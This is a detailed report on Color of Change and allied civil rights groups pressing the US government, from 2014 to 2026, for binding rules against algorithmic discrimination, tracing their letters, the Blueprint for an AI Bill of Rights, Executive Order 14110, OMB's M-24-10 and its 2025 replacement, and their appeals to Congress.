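# Color of Change and the civil rights coalition on US federal AI policy

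## The groups, their letters and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2014–2022

Color of Change is a US online racial justice organization. Since 2021 it has joined other civil rights, technology policy, labor and consumer groups in pressing the federal government for enforceable rules against discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI) and other automated systems. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a much older alliance of national organizations, leads many of these efforts. The coalition has no fixed membership and in practice consists of whoever signs a given letter. Its early work runs from a 2014 statement on "big data" to the 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of five non-binding principles from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president.

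### The two organizations

Color of Change began in 2005 in response to Hurricane Katrina. It calls itself the nation's largest online racial justice organization and claims "several million members". The MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, put membership at more than 7 million and described the group's work on criminal justice, economic and media justice, and Black political influence. AI policy is therefore one part of a broad program. Black PR Wire's *Nationally Renowned Civil Rights Leader Joins Color Of Change as New President* (2025) announced that Nadine Smith, the founding executive director of Equality Florida, would become president and chief executive on January 12, 2026. Color of Change has since quoted Smith in that role.

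Thirty organizations founded The Leadership Conference in 1950. Its *The Coalition* puts the current membership at more than 200, including the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), large labor unions and disability groups. According to its *Strength in Coalition*, The Leadership Conference lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Much of its AI work consists of asking agencies to apply such laws to software.

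The Leadership Conference's member list in August 2026 included the ACLU but not Color of Change. Upturn, a research and advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy & Technology were not on the list either, though both appear on many of the letters.

### What a signature shows

Most of the coalition's public record consists of sign-on letters. A few lead groups draft and circulate each letter, and other organizations decide whether to sign, so some signers may have had no part in the writing.

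The contact details at the end of the letters give a rough idea of who led. On the three 2021 letters that Color of Change signed, the contacts are Olga Akselrod of the ACLU and Harlan Yu of Upturn in July, Corrine Yu of the Leadership Conference in October, and Kate Ruane of the ACLU in November. None is a Color of Change employee. This is fairly weak evidence about drafting, since a signer can comment on a draft without being listed as a contact, but it gives no reason to credit Color of Change with the text. Attribution is easier for documents the organization issued in its own name, such as the Black Tech Agenda, its program for Congress.

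The July letter, the ACLU's *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy* (2021), states in a footnote that not all signers had endorsed the detailed recommendations attached to it, so a group's signature does not by itself show that the group supported them.

### Algorithmic discrimination and disparate impact

Algorithmic discrimination, the harm at issue, occurs when an automated system contributes to unjustified different treatment or worse outcomes for people in a legally protected group. The system need not be new or sophisticated. ACLU's *Recommendations to the Interagency Policy Committee on AI and Equity* (2022) cites consumer credit scores from the 1980s and pretrial risk tools that go back to at least the 1990s.

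A hiring tool that is given no data on applicants' race can still reject Black applicants more often than white ones. A plaintiff could rarely prove that this was intentional. Under the legal test called disparate impact, however, a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful without proof of intent. Whether federal law should keep that test became a major dispute in 2025.

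If an employer's screening software passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.67. Under the four-fifths threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The software would have had to pass 48 Black applicants to reach that threshold.

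The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a ratio below it does not prove that a screen is illegal. If six out of ten people pass in one group and four out of ten in another, the ratio is also 0.67, but the gap is two people and could easily be luck. If the gap is real, the employer can still defend the screen as related to the job and necessary to the business. A challenger can respond that another method would serve the employer as well and exclude fewer people.

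This defense worried the eight groups that wrote the hiring memo attached to the July 2021 letter. They warned that employers might read the 1978 guidelines as letting them "validate" a screen by correlation alone, even where the correlation rested on factors clearly unrelated to job performance. This matters for machine learning, which works by finding correlations. The groups also complained that the guidelines predate the Americans with Disabilities Act and do not address disability or age discrimination.

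### The principles of 2014 and 2020

The coalition had taken a position on automated decisions well before 2021. In February 2014, civil rights and media justice organizations released the Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data, which called on government and business to respect equal opportunity and equal justice when they build and use data-driven technology. The Obama White House cited the principles in a report that May, and its staff concluded that big data analytics could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment and other fields.

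The Leadership Conference and other groups issued an updated version in 2020. The Leadership Conference's *Letter to Ambassador Rice on Civil Rights and AI* contains a summary of its six aims:

- ending high-tech profiling
- ensuring justice in automated decisions
- preserving constitutional principles
- making technology serve people historically subject to discrimination
- defining responsible use of personal information and strengthening individual rights
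- making systems transparent and accountable

The July 2021 signers wrote that "many of us" had worked on the 2014 text but did not say which of them had, so their letter does not show whether Color of Change was involved.

### Three letters in 2021

On July 13, 2021, 27 organizations, including Color of Change, wrote to Eric Lander, Lynne Parker and Alondra Nelson, who led science and AI policy at the White House. They complained that the technology priorities of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) lacked the focus on racial equity that President Biden had promised elsewhere. Two Trump-era policies were still in force: a 2019 executive order to reduce barriers to AI development and 2020 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that put innovation first. The administration had also just appointed an AI research task force with no members whose work focused on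 algorithmic bias, civil liberties or accountability.

The signers made three requests. They wanted OSTP to help other agencies identify where technology was creating barriers for people of color and to devise rules, guidance and enforcement in response. They asked for seats for civil rights groups and affected communities on task forces and advisory boards, because public comment periods were not enough. Finally, they requested federal research money to study how to prevent discrimination by AI and to make the technology industry more diverse.

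All this is fairly general. The specific demands are in three memos sent to the agencies with the letter, and Color of Change signed none of them. Eight groups signed the hiring memo, including the ACLU, Upturn and the Leadership Conference. Seven groups signed both the housing and the financial services memos, but the Leadership Conference signed neither.

According to the hiring memo, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, had not acted on any complaint involving new hiring technology as of January 2021. Rejected applicants rarely know what software screened them out, so the groups urged the commission to open investigations without waiting for complaints. They also wanted the Labor Department's auditors to ask federal contractors which selection procedures they used, a question the standard audit did not include.

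Seven groups asked the housing department to make clear that an advertising platform can be liable when its delivery algorithm steers housing ads away from protected groups. This can happen even when the advertiser targets a whole region. The seven groups also wanted the Federal Trade Commission to study the tenant screening industry, using its power to demand information from companies. They asked financial regulators to do their own fair lending tests and to redefine "model risk" to cover discriminatory outcomes for consumers as well as losses to the lender.

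The White House had taken small steps by the time of the second letter. On October 8 Lander and Nelson called for a "bill of rights" for AI, and OSTP opened an inquiry into facial recognition and other biometric tools, as O'Brien reported in *White House proposes tech bill of rights to safeguard against harmful use*. On October 27 the Leadership Conference and 83 other organizations, again including Color of Change, wrote to Susan Rice, the director of the Domestic Policy Council, rather than to OSTP. In a footnote they counted Lander and Nelson's work among several "important discrete actions" but said that the government still had no overall strategy.

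The groups argued that without leadership from the top of the White House, AI policy would keep centering the technology industry and leave civil rights at the margins. They added, in the dated copy published as Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Urging Ambassador Susan Rice to Protect Civil Rights* (2021), that discriminatory and deceptive data practices in the private sector continued "largely unchecked". Three of their four requests, to assess how technology drives inequity, consult widely and fund research, closely follow the July letter. The fourth, which was new, asked the administration to ensure that federal and federally funded programs comply with anti-discrimination law when they use AI. This request is the most legally concrete of the four because it concerns existing duties.

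The third letter has the narrowest request. On November 17 eight groups wrote to Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, who was about to choose the members of the National AI Advisory Committee and its subcommittee on law enforcement. In the letter, which the ACLU (2021) published, they asked her to choose people with experience in civil rights and civil liberties law, and in reducing bias throughout the life of an automated system. They proposed no names, explaining that some of the groups have a policy of taking no position on nominees. The request follows directly from the July letter, whose 27 signers had mentioned the same committee as a place where civil rights groups belonged. Color of Change's name probably means more on a list of eight than on one of 84, though here too the contact was at the ACLU.

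### How OSTP made the Blueprint

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) spent about a year gathering views. It co-hosted six panel discussions, held listening sessions, took comments by email and met privately with companies and advocates. The appendix recording this work lists Color of Change twice, among the 130 responses to the biometrics inquiry and among the organizations OSTP met. Color of Change had no panelist, while Upturn and MediaJustice, which also signed the July letter, had one each.

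Both lists are long and include Google, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce's technology center. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, and the data company Palantir also answered the biometrics inquiry, and Meta was among the companies OSTP met. OSTP said that some of its meetings produced ideas for the Blueprint and others only general background, but it did not say which participants were in which meetings, so the list shows who had access to OSTP but not whose advice it took.

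The official digest of the biometrics responses also does not help in tracing what Color of Change asked for, because it deliberately leaves respondents unnamed. In *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information*, Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues (2022) condensed more than 1,000 pages and counted 47 submissions from industry, 38 from nonprofit and advocacy groups and 26 from academia. Respondents from all sides wanted people to control their own data and policy to avoid bias, and many warned that biometric surveillance could chill free speech.

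Despite that general agreement, industry and civil society wanted different policies. According to Biometric Update's *Industry, civil society weigh in on biometrics policy*, Clearview AI told OSTP that facial recognition was a critical public safety tool and suggested safeguards, including a ban on using it against people engaged in constitutionally protected activity. One group of legal experts and advocates wanted moratoriums on mandatory participation in biometric systems. Avi Golan, the chief executive of the facial recognition company Oosto, asked for one national policy in place of a "patchwork quilt" of state rules. That argument returned in the later fight over preemption, or whether federal law should displace state law.

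The coalition made its most detailed requests of this period in a memo sent to the White House on July 5, 2022, three months before the Blueprint. The memo, which the ACLU published, came from an unnamed working group of civil rights and technology organizations, with Corrine Yu of the Leadership Conference as contact. It has no list of signers, so Color of Change's part in it is unknown.

The working group wanted OMB to tell agencies how to buy and use AI. It also wanted the Justice Department to sort technologies by their risk to civil rights. Some would be banned, high-risk ones would need advance clearance, and moderate-risk ones would face transparency and testing requirements. The group proposed a categorical ban on police use of certain tools, such as predictive policing and facial recognition. The memo also describes partial progress on the 2021 requests. The EEOC had started an initiative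 on AI and, with the Justice Department, had issued guidance on AI under disability law, which the working group called a "concrete win". But the group was still asking for the study of tenant screening companies.

### The five principles

OSTP published the Blueprint on October 4, 2022. It covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services, whether or not the system counts as AI. Each principle comes with practices for those who design and use such systems:

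- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before deployment, and one possible outcome of the test should be a decision not to deploy it.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Developers and users should check for disparities between groups before a system goes into use and keep checking afterwards.
- **Data privacy.** A system should collect only the data strictly necessary for its specific context.
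- **Notice and explanation.** People should get a plain-language notice that an automated system is in use, and an explanation of how it contributed to a decision about them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback.** People should be able to opt out in favor of a human where appropriate, and to appeal to a person when the system makes an error.

In the Blueprint's opening disclaimer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) described the document as "non-binding" and said it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint changes no existing statute, regulation or policy, and nobody can sue under it. Its principles also do not prohibit or limit any lawful activity by police, national security or intelligence agencies. OSTP wrote, for example, that notifying the person affected might not be appropriate in law enforcement.

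### How the text compares with the requests

The Blueprint's recommendations on testing come close to what the coalition had asked for. The 2021 housing memo called for regular audits throughout the life of a model, with public results. OSTP recommended disparity testing before and after deployment, independent evaluation and a published impact assessment "whenever possible". The same seven groups wanted an end to digital surveillance of tenants. OSTP wrote that continuous surveillance should not be used in housing, work or education where it is likely to limit people's rights. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination covers unjustified impacts as well as unjustified different treatment, so it includes the idea behind disparate impact. But OSTP said only that such discrimination "may" violate the law, depending on the circumstances.

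The resemblance shows that OSTP and the groups had similar ideas, but not who persuaded whom. It is especially weak evidence of influence by Color of Change, which had not signed the memos with the closest matches.

The 2021 letters mostly asked the government to investigate, write rules, appoint people and fund research. OSTP's Blueprint instead advised everyone who builds or uses automated systems. Its five principles do not order any agency to open a case, and they reserve no seats for civil rights groups, although they do recommend consulting affected communities during development. The Blueprint also did not displace existing policy, so it left in place the Trump-era guidance that the July signers had complained about.

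The coalition's 2020 principles and OSTP's five differ most on policing. The coalition lists "Ending high-tech profiling" first, while OSTP has no separate principle on it. The nearest equivalent is a sentence under data privacy about freedom from "unchecked surveillance", and the disclaimer makes that sentence much weaker when applied to police.

### First reactions

Two weeks after publishing the Blueprint, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2022) released a collection of statements praising it. Maya Wiley, the Leadership Conference's president, said the Blueprint laid out important principles and identified next steps for public and private bodies. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund also applauded it, as did two software industry associations, whose members had no obligations under it. The collection contains no statement from Color of Change, which later campaigned with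 others to make the principles binding.

OSTP cut criticism and calls for further action from some of the statements it quoted. It kept the praise from ReNika Moore, who directed the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, but left out Moore's call for concrete enforcement and regulation. It also left out Moore's request for "no loopholes or carve-outs" in law enforcement and national security, where Moore said the harms were more common and severe for marginalized groups. OSTP quoted Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital rights group, as saying that the document could have a "monumental impact" on the civil liberties of Black and Latino people, but cut the second half of the sentence, in which Escoto complained that it "conspicuously omits safeguards" against other discriminatory effects. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had said that the principles needed action by Congress to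 take full effect. OSTP left that out too, but kept a similar appeal from Consumer Reports.

These groups thought the Blueprint was a good text that lacked force. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, objected to the text itself. "We don't need a blueprint, we need bans," he said in a statement (S.T.O.P., 2022). His group feared that by describing how police might use AI responsibly, the White House would make police use of AI seem normal and speed up the discrimination it meant to prevent. The coalition's own position on policing was similar, since the working group's July memo had asked for bans on some of the same tools.

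## The push to make the Blueprint binding, 2023–2025

In 2023 the coalition tried to turn the Blueprint's advice into binding rules for federal agencies. It got a good part of what it wanted on the government's own use of AI, though the strictest rules were in force for only about four months. Color of Change signed two of the three main letters.

### Three letters in 2023

On June 13, 2023, 63 organizations, including Color of Change, wrote to the heads of the Domestic Policy Council, OSTP and OMB. In The Leadership Conference's *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*, they mainly asked that the guidance OMB was already preparing on agencies' use of AI require the Blueprint's steps for every automated system that the government develops, uses, buys or funds. They also asked agencies to finish work already promised, such as housing department guidance on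 tenant screening, and the White House to consult the public more.

A month later, on July 12, Vice President Kamala Harris met civil rights, labor and consumer leaders to discuss the risks of AI. The White House listed ten participants, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference, Harlan Yu of Upturn, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO labor federation, but no one from Color of Change.

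Later in July, when the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, it also said that it was developing an executive order. The coalition changed its request in response. On August 3 the Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, and eight other groups, not including Color of Change, asked President Biden to write the Blueprint into the order. Their letter is the fullest statement of the coalition's case. The groups argued that biased systems "are broken and not fit for purpose", so an agency should not use a system until someone has shown that it is effective, safe and nondiscriminatory. They added that because the government is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology, its rules would influence what companies sell to everyone else.

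The third letter, on September 5, again has 63 names, though one group seems to appear twice. The Center for American Progress (2023) heads the list and Color of Change is on it. Fewer than half of the June signers signed again, and the ACLU and Upturn were among those who did not. The groups asked Biden to do five things in the order:

- require all federal agencies, contractors and grantees to follow the Blueprint in their AI systems
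- exempt no part of the government, including law enforcement and national security
- have agencies submit plans within 90 days and finish the work within a year
- direct agencies to write any new regulations needed to realize the Blueprint's goals
- adopt data minimization standards for agencies, meaning limits on collecting more data than a service needs, and support federal privacy legislation

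The contacts listed on the three letters work for the Leadership Conference, the Center for Democracy & Technology or, on the August and September letters, the Center for American Progress. As in 2021, Color of Change is recorded as a signer, and nothing in the record indicates that it drafted anything.

### Why the legal vehicle mattered

The September signers said it would not be enough for OMB to include the Blueprint in its guidance, as the nine groups had said in August. In June, when no order was on offer, the coalition had asked OMB to issue guidance that included the Blueprint.

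An OMB memo can direct how agencies use AI themselves, but it is a poor tool for reaching landlords, employers or local police departments. A president can use an executive order to instruct the whole executive branch, including the departments that enforce housing and employment law, and can attach the same conditions to contracts and grants. The president also decides how far OMB may go, so if Biden exempted national security from the order, OMB could hardly cover it in a memo.

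The next president can also revoke an executive order in a day, and people harmed by an agency's software normally cannot sue under it. But OMB's guidance rested partly on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. Congress had told OMB to issue guidance and keep it up to date, whoever was president. The coalition did not discuss this difference in its letters, which became important in 2025.

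### What Executive Order 14110 did

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. At the ceremony he said he was acting "with the help of civil rights leaders here today" but did not name them, according to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023).

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) has a separate section on civil rights. In it, Biden gave the housing department 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening and on how fair housing law applies to online advertising, including ads delivered by algorithms. Seven groups had asked for very similar guidance in their 2021 housing memo. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. The health and agriculture departments had to address how states use automated systems to run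 benefit programs, including when people can appeal to a human reviewer. The Attorney General had 90 days to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices to discuss algorithmic discrimination.

Most of these tasks produce guidance, plans or meetings. Biden only "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to act, because his order did not cover independent regulators.

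President Biden asked the Attorney General to report within a year on the use of AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance, predictive policing and forensic analysis. The report was to identify where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate, and to recommend safeguards and limits on its use. The coalition's working group had asked for outright bans on some of these tools in July 2022.

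Biden gave OMB 150 days to write rules for agencies' own AI. The rules had to include minimum practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety. He listed six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and a risk management framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): public consultation, checks on data quality, work against disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination, notice, continuous monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. The Blueprint therefore became binding mainly through OMB's rules, a route the coalition had proposed in June but called insufficient in September.

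### Which uses OMB's memo covered

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the rules on March 28, 2024, the last day Biden had allowed. The document, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), is usually called M-24-10.

OMB defined AI as rights-impacting if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's or organization's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It also listed uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, including facial recognition and crime forecasting by law enforcement, risk assessments in immigration cases, tenant screening, credit scoring, hiring and firing, and decisions on eligibility for benefits.

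The presumption applied if the software would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, an easier test to meet than being a principal basis for it. But each agency's Chief AI Officer, a post every agency had to fill, could decide that a listed use did not meet the definition. The officer had to base this decision on a written risk assessment of the particular system and report it to OMB within 30 days.

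### What an agency had to do

Suppose an agency wants software to rank people who apply for its jobs. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list, so the agency has to complete several steps before using the software:

1. **Impact assessment.** The agency writes down the purpose, the expected benefit, the risks, and where the data came from. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks, it should not use the software.
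2. **Testing.** It tests the software in conditions close to those of real use. If the vendor withholds the code, the agency can test by feeding in cases and studying the results.
3. **Independent review.** An office that had no direct part in developing the system checks the assessment and the test results.
4. **Discrimination check.** The agency looks for data that could stand in for race, age or another protected trait, and for significant differences in performance between groups. If it cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it has to stop using the software for decisions, where the law allows.
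5. **Consultation.** It seeks the views of affected communities and takes them into account.

Once the software is in use, the agency must monitor it for discrimination, review and retest it at least once a year, and train the staff who rely on it. It must notify applicants of adverse decisions in which the software played a part. Where practicable, it must offer them an appeal to a person and a way to opt out of the automated process.

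Under M-24-10, agencies had until December 1, 2024 to bring AI already in use into compliance or stop using it. This requirement makes the memo much stronger than the Blueprint, in which OSTP could only make recommendations.

The discrimination check had a practical weakness because an agency that does not record applicants' race cannot easily compare selection rates by race. Some commenters wanted agencies to collect more demographic data, and others objected on privacy grounds. OMB said in its reply to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), that it had focused the final text on data that agencies could readily get. That avoids a privacy problem, but some disparities would probably have gone unmeasured.

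### Waivers and exemptions

A Chief AI Officer could waive any of these requirements for a particular system by finding, in writing, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad, and the officer who granted waivers was also responsible for advocating for AI within the agency. Agencies could also ask OMB for up to one extra year to comply.

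M-24-10 exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and did not apply to AI used as part of a national security system. Police and immigration agencies had no general exemption, but several of their duties were lighter. For example, they did not have to let people opt out of AI used solely in criminal investigations, and they could delay telling a suspect about an adverse decision.

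### The comments on the draft

OMB had published a draft in November 2023 and invited comments. The Leadership Conference (2023) and 38 other organizations replied on December 5. Color of Change did not sign the reply. It may have commented separately or helped in some other way, but it has no visible part in the coalition's most detailed response to the rules it had asked for in June.

The signers called the draft's requirements "appropriate and reasonable" and urged OMB to keep them, particularly the duty to consider disparate impact. They worried most about waivers. They wanted waivers to expire, agencies to consider less harmful alternatives before granting them, and the public to see which ones had been granted. They also asked OMB to cover federal grants to state and local governments, and warned that the notice and appeal provisions fell short of what the Constitution requires for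 government decisions about public benefits. They did not repeat the September demand to end the exemption for national security.

OMB accepted the point about publicity and, in the final memo, told agencies to certify each waiver every year and publish a summary with the reasons. The Leadership Conference had asked for this change, but OMB attributed it to "some commenters", so the group cannot be given sole credit. OMB did not set an expiry date for waivers. It also declined to cover grants, saying that the statutes and Biden's order dealt with agencies' own use of AI. Instead, it encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when choosing criteria for grants.

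### The September demands and the results

The table compares the five demands with the order and M-24-10. It treats law enforcement and national security separately because the results differed.

| Demand of September 2023 | What the order and M-24-10 provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint binding on agencies, contractors and grantees | Practices derived from it for agencies' AI, including AI bought from or run by contractors; grantees left out | Partly met |
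| No exemption for law enforcement | Many police uses presumed rights-impacting, with lighter duties on notice and opt-out | Partly met |
| No exemption for national security | National security systems and intelligence agencies exempt | Not met |
| Plans in 90 days, full implementation in a year | Plans due about 11 months after the order, minimum practices after 13, with extensions possible | Partly met |
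| New regulations to realize the Blueprint | Mostly guidance; independent regulators encouraged to consider rules | Not met |
| Data minimization standards and support for privacy legislation | No general minimization standard; Biden called on Congress to limit data collection | Partly met |

No demand was met in full, but the first row matters most because the requirement to test a system for discrimination or stop using it was new and applied across the civilian government.

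### Critics on both sides

Many commenters thought the draft was too lenient on policing. They asked OMB to prohibit certain uses outright, including predictive policing, emotion recognition, and risk scores in law enforcement and immigration. OMB refused, saying agencies already had to stop using any system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. That answer depends on police agencies judging their own tools fairly. Commenters also feared that an agency could escape the rules by labeling a policing or immigration system "national security." OMB replied that federal law limits the use of that label and that Biden's order required the exemption.

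The lack of conditions on grants was arguably a bigger gap. Most American police officers work for state and local governments, which M-24-10 did not bind. The nine groups had anticipated this in August, when they asked that any automated system that local police buy with federal money comply with the Blueprint.

Other commenters thought OMB was asking too much. Some said the definitions would cover harmless uses, and some found the notice requirements too burdensome. Others said documenting all the training data was not feasible for systems trained on huge datasets and could expose trade secrets. OMB made some concessions, adjusting the definitions and moving the deadline from August 1 to December 1, 2024. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which is not a vendor, also raised the problem of complexity, finding that agencies and companies could struggle to reconcile the growing body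 of AI guidance with existing procurement rules.

One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal power to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB cited the two AI statutes and its older authority over government information technology. This seems a fairly strong answer, since the rules applied only to the government's own conduct. Biden's legal authority was more contestable in another part of the order, where he used the Defense Production Act, a law for national emergencies, to make companies report on their most powerful AI systems. The civil rights provisions did not depend on that law.

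### Revocation and replacement

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). M-24-10 stayed in place after the revocation until April 3, when OMB replaced it with a new memo, M-25-21. By then, the 2024 minimum practices had been mandatory for about four months.

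The new administration argued that the old rules slowed agencies down. In a White House statement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

Much of the structure survived nonetheless. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) still requires agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers, publish inventories of their AI and apply minimum practices to risky uses, now called "high-impact". Agencies must also stop using a high-impact system if they cannot properly reduce its risks. According to the law firm affiliate ML Strategies, the category includes AI used as the basis for decisions about civil rights, housing, credit and employment, and agencies must test these systems before deployment and complete impact assessments. National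 security systems remain exempt.

The 2025 memo differs in emphasis, however. OMB told agencies in 2024 to reduce disparities that "decrease equity" as well as those that lead to unlawful discrimination, but it mentions only "unlawful discrimination" in the scope of the 2025 memo. OMB also wants agency heads to delegate decisions about accepting risk so that officials can act quickly. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists waivers among the changes, although Chief AI Officers could already grant them under M-24-10.

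These weaker safeguards were still in force in 2026. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to report every high-impact use individually, but much depends on which uses they count as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management. Under M-24-10, an agency had to presume that pre-employment screening affected people's rights unless its Chief AI Officer showed otherwise in writing.

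## The case put to Congress for law over self-regulation, 2022–2024

The coalition needed Congress to pass laws placing new duties on private lenders, landlords and employers, whom OMB's memos did not bind. Color of Change argued for such laws both on its own and through the coalition.

### The Black Tech Agenda

On September 13, 2022, three weeks before OSTP published the Blueprint, Color of Change (2022) launched the Black Tech Agenda, a program for Congress covering antitrust, privacy and surveillance, algorithmic discrimination, broadband, net neutrality, and disinformation. Its proposal on algorithms would require companies to undergo independent audits for discrimination in their decision-making and to repair the harm already done.

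Senators Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren and Representatives Robin Kelly and Pramila Jayapal, all Democrats, endorsed the agenda. Rashad Robinson, then president of Color of Change, presented it as the alternative to self-regulation and accused Silicon Valley of offering "fake solutions to real problems".

Color of Change rewrote the agenda in 2024, after generative AI had spread. The new edition, *Advancing Equity and Reimagining Technology*, credits Nasser Eledroos, Color of Change's policy lead on technology, with leading the research and writing. It is much more specific about AI than the previous one. Color of Change wanted companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and when AI helps decide on a job, loan, home or medical treatment. It also wanted a public registry of government systems and regular outside audits of the tools employers use.

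The 2024 edition also calls for bans, which the 2022 launch announcement does not mention. Color of Change wanted Congress and the states to end police use of facial recognition and to keep AI out of predictive policing, pretrial risk assessment, sentencing and parole.

### The companies' voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies joined them in September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) summarizes the commitments as promises to make products safe before release, secure the companies' systems and earn public trust. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

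The July commitments applied only to generative models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. They did not cover tenant screening scores or mortgage pricing formulas, so a company could keep every promise and still sell software that discriminated in the ways the coalition complained about.

The coalition's main objection to self-regulation was the lack of enforcement. In the 2024 agenda, Color of Change argued that companies can ignore voluntary guidelines and that they control the results when they audit themselves. Senator Amy Klobuchar drew a similar conclusion in November 2023, after Meta and Microsoft announced voluntary measures on AI in elections. "We can't just rely on voluntary steps," she said, as Miller (2023) reported in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*.

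Color of Change has nonetheless sought voluntary changes from companies. It says it persuaded the AI companies Anthropic and ElevenLabs to expand their election policies to better address the targeting of Black voters. This is some evidence that pressure can work without a law, though a company can drop such a policy at any time.

### Nine closed forums

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, wanted candid discussion among people who rarely met. They kept the press out, and other senators could not ask questions at the first forum. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

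After six forums, Miller counted 108 attendees, including 44 from industry (41 percent), nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. The civil society figure includes labor unions and think tanks as far apart as the Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation, so it is not a count of the coalition's allies.

A head count is also a poor measure of who had the senators' attention. About 60 percent of the guests at the first forum were public figures from well-known technology companies, and more than 65 senators attended. On November 8, when Robinson spoke, 11 senators besides the hosts attended part of at least one of that day's two forums.

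Coalition leaders took part in the forums, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference at the first, Derrick Johnson of the NAACP at the second and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law at the fifth. Wiley later told Roll Call that industry groups had pushed innovation in the discussions rather than protections for marginalized people (*Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*, 2024).

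Robinson was one of 16 guests at the sixth forum, on privacy and liability. The forum had two hours, one for each subject, so each guest would have had about seven and a half minutes if the time had been split equally. Robinson's written statement is the best available record of his case.

### Robinson's argument

Robinson (2023) argued in his *Statement to the United States Senate Insight Forum on Artificial Intelligence* that, because policing has long been biased against Black people, software trained on police records may predict what the police will do rather than where crime will happen. He saw the same danger in lending, housing and health care, where past decisions also shape the records.

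Robinson suggested that companies would not fix this out of goodwill, just as carmakers had not made cars safe out of "benevolence". Car safety came from laws and regulators that could hold manufacturers to account. He also wanted people to be able to find out about the AI systems that affect them, much as they can read a food label. He called Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed nine days earlier, a positive step, but asked Congress to treat it as a "legislative prescription" and add enforcement and money.

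The car comparison is useful but incomplete, because a driver knows when the brakes fail, while a rejected tenant may never learn that software produced a score. A law that only let people sue would therefore miss many cases, which is why the demands for disclosure and audits are important.

Robinson was not against AI as such. He thought it could help find patterns of police misconduct, and on policing he asked for strict safeguards before use, a milder position than the bans in the 2024 agenda. He named four bills that he wanted Congress to pass:

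- **Algorithmic Accountability Act.** Companies would have to assess their automated decision systems for harm and fix what they found. Sponsors had introduced versions since 2019, but neither chamber had voted on one.
- **American Data Privacy and Protection Act.** This bill would have limited the personal data that companies collect and barred discriminatory uses of it. A House committee approved it by a large bipartisan majority in 2022, but it lapsed without a vote of the full House, ten months before Robinson spoke.
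- **Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act.** Government agencies could no longer buy personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not.
- **Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act.** Congress would create a new agency to regulate online platforms. Neither chamber voted on it.

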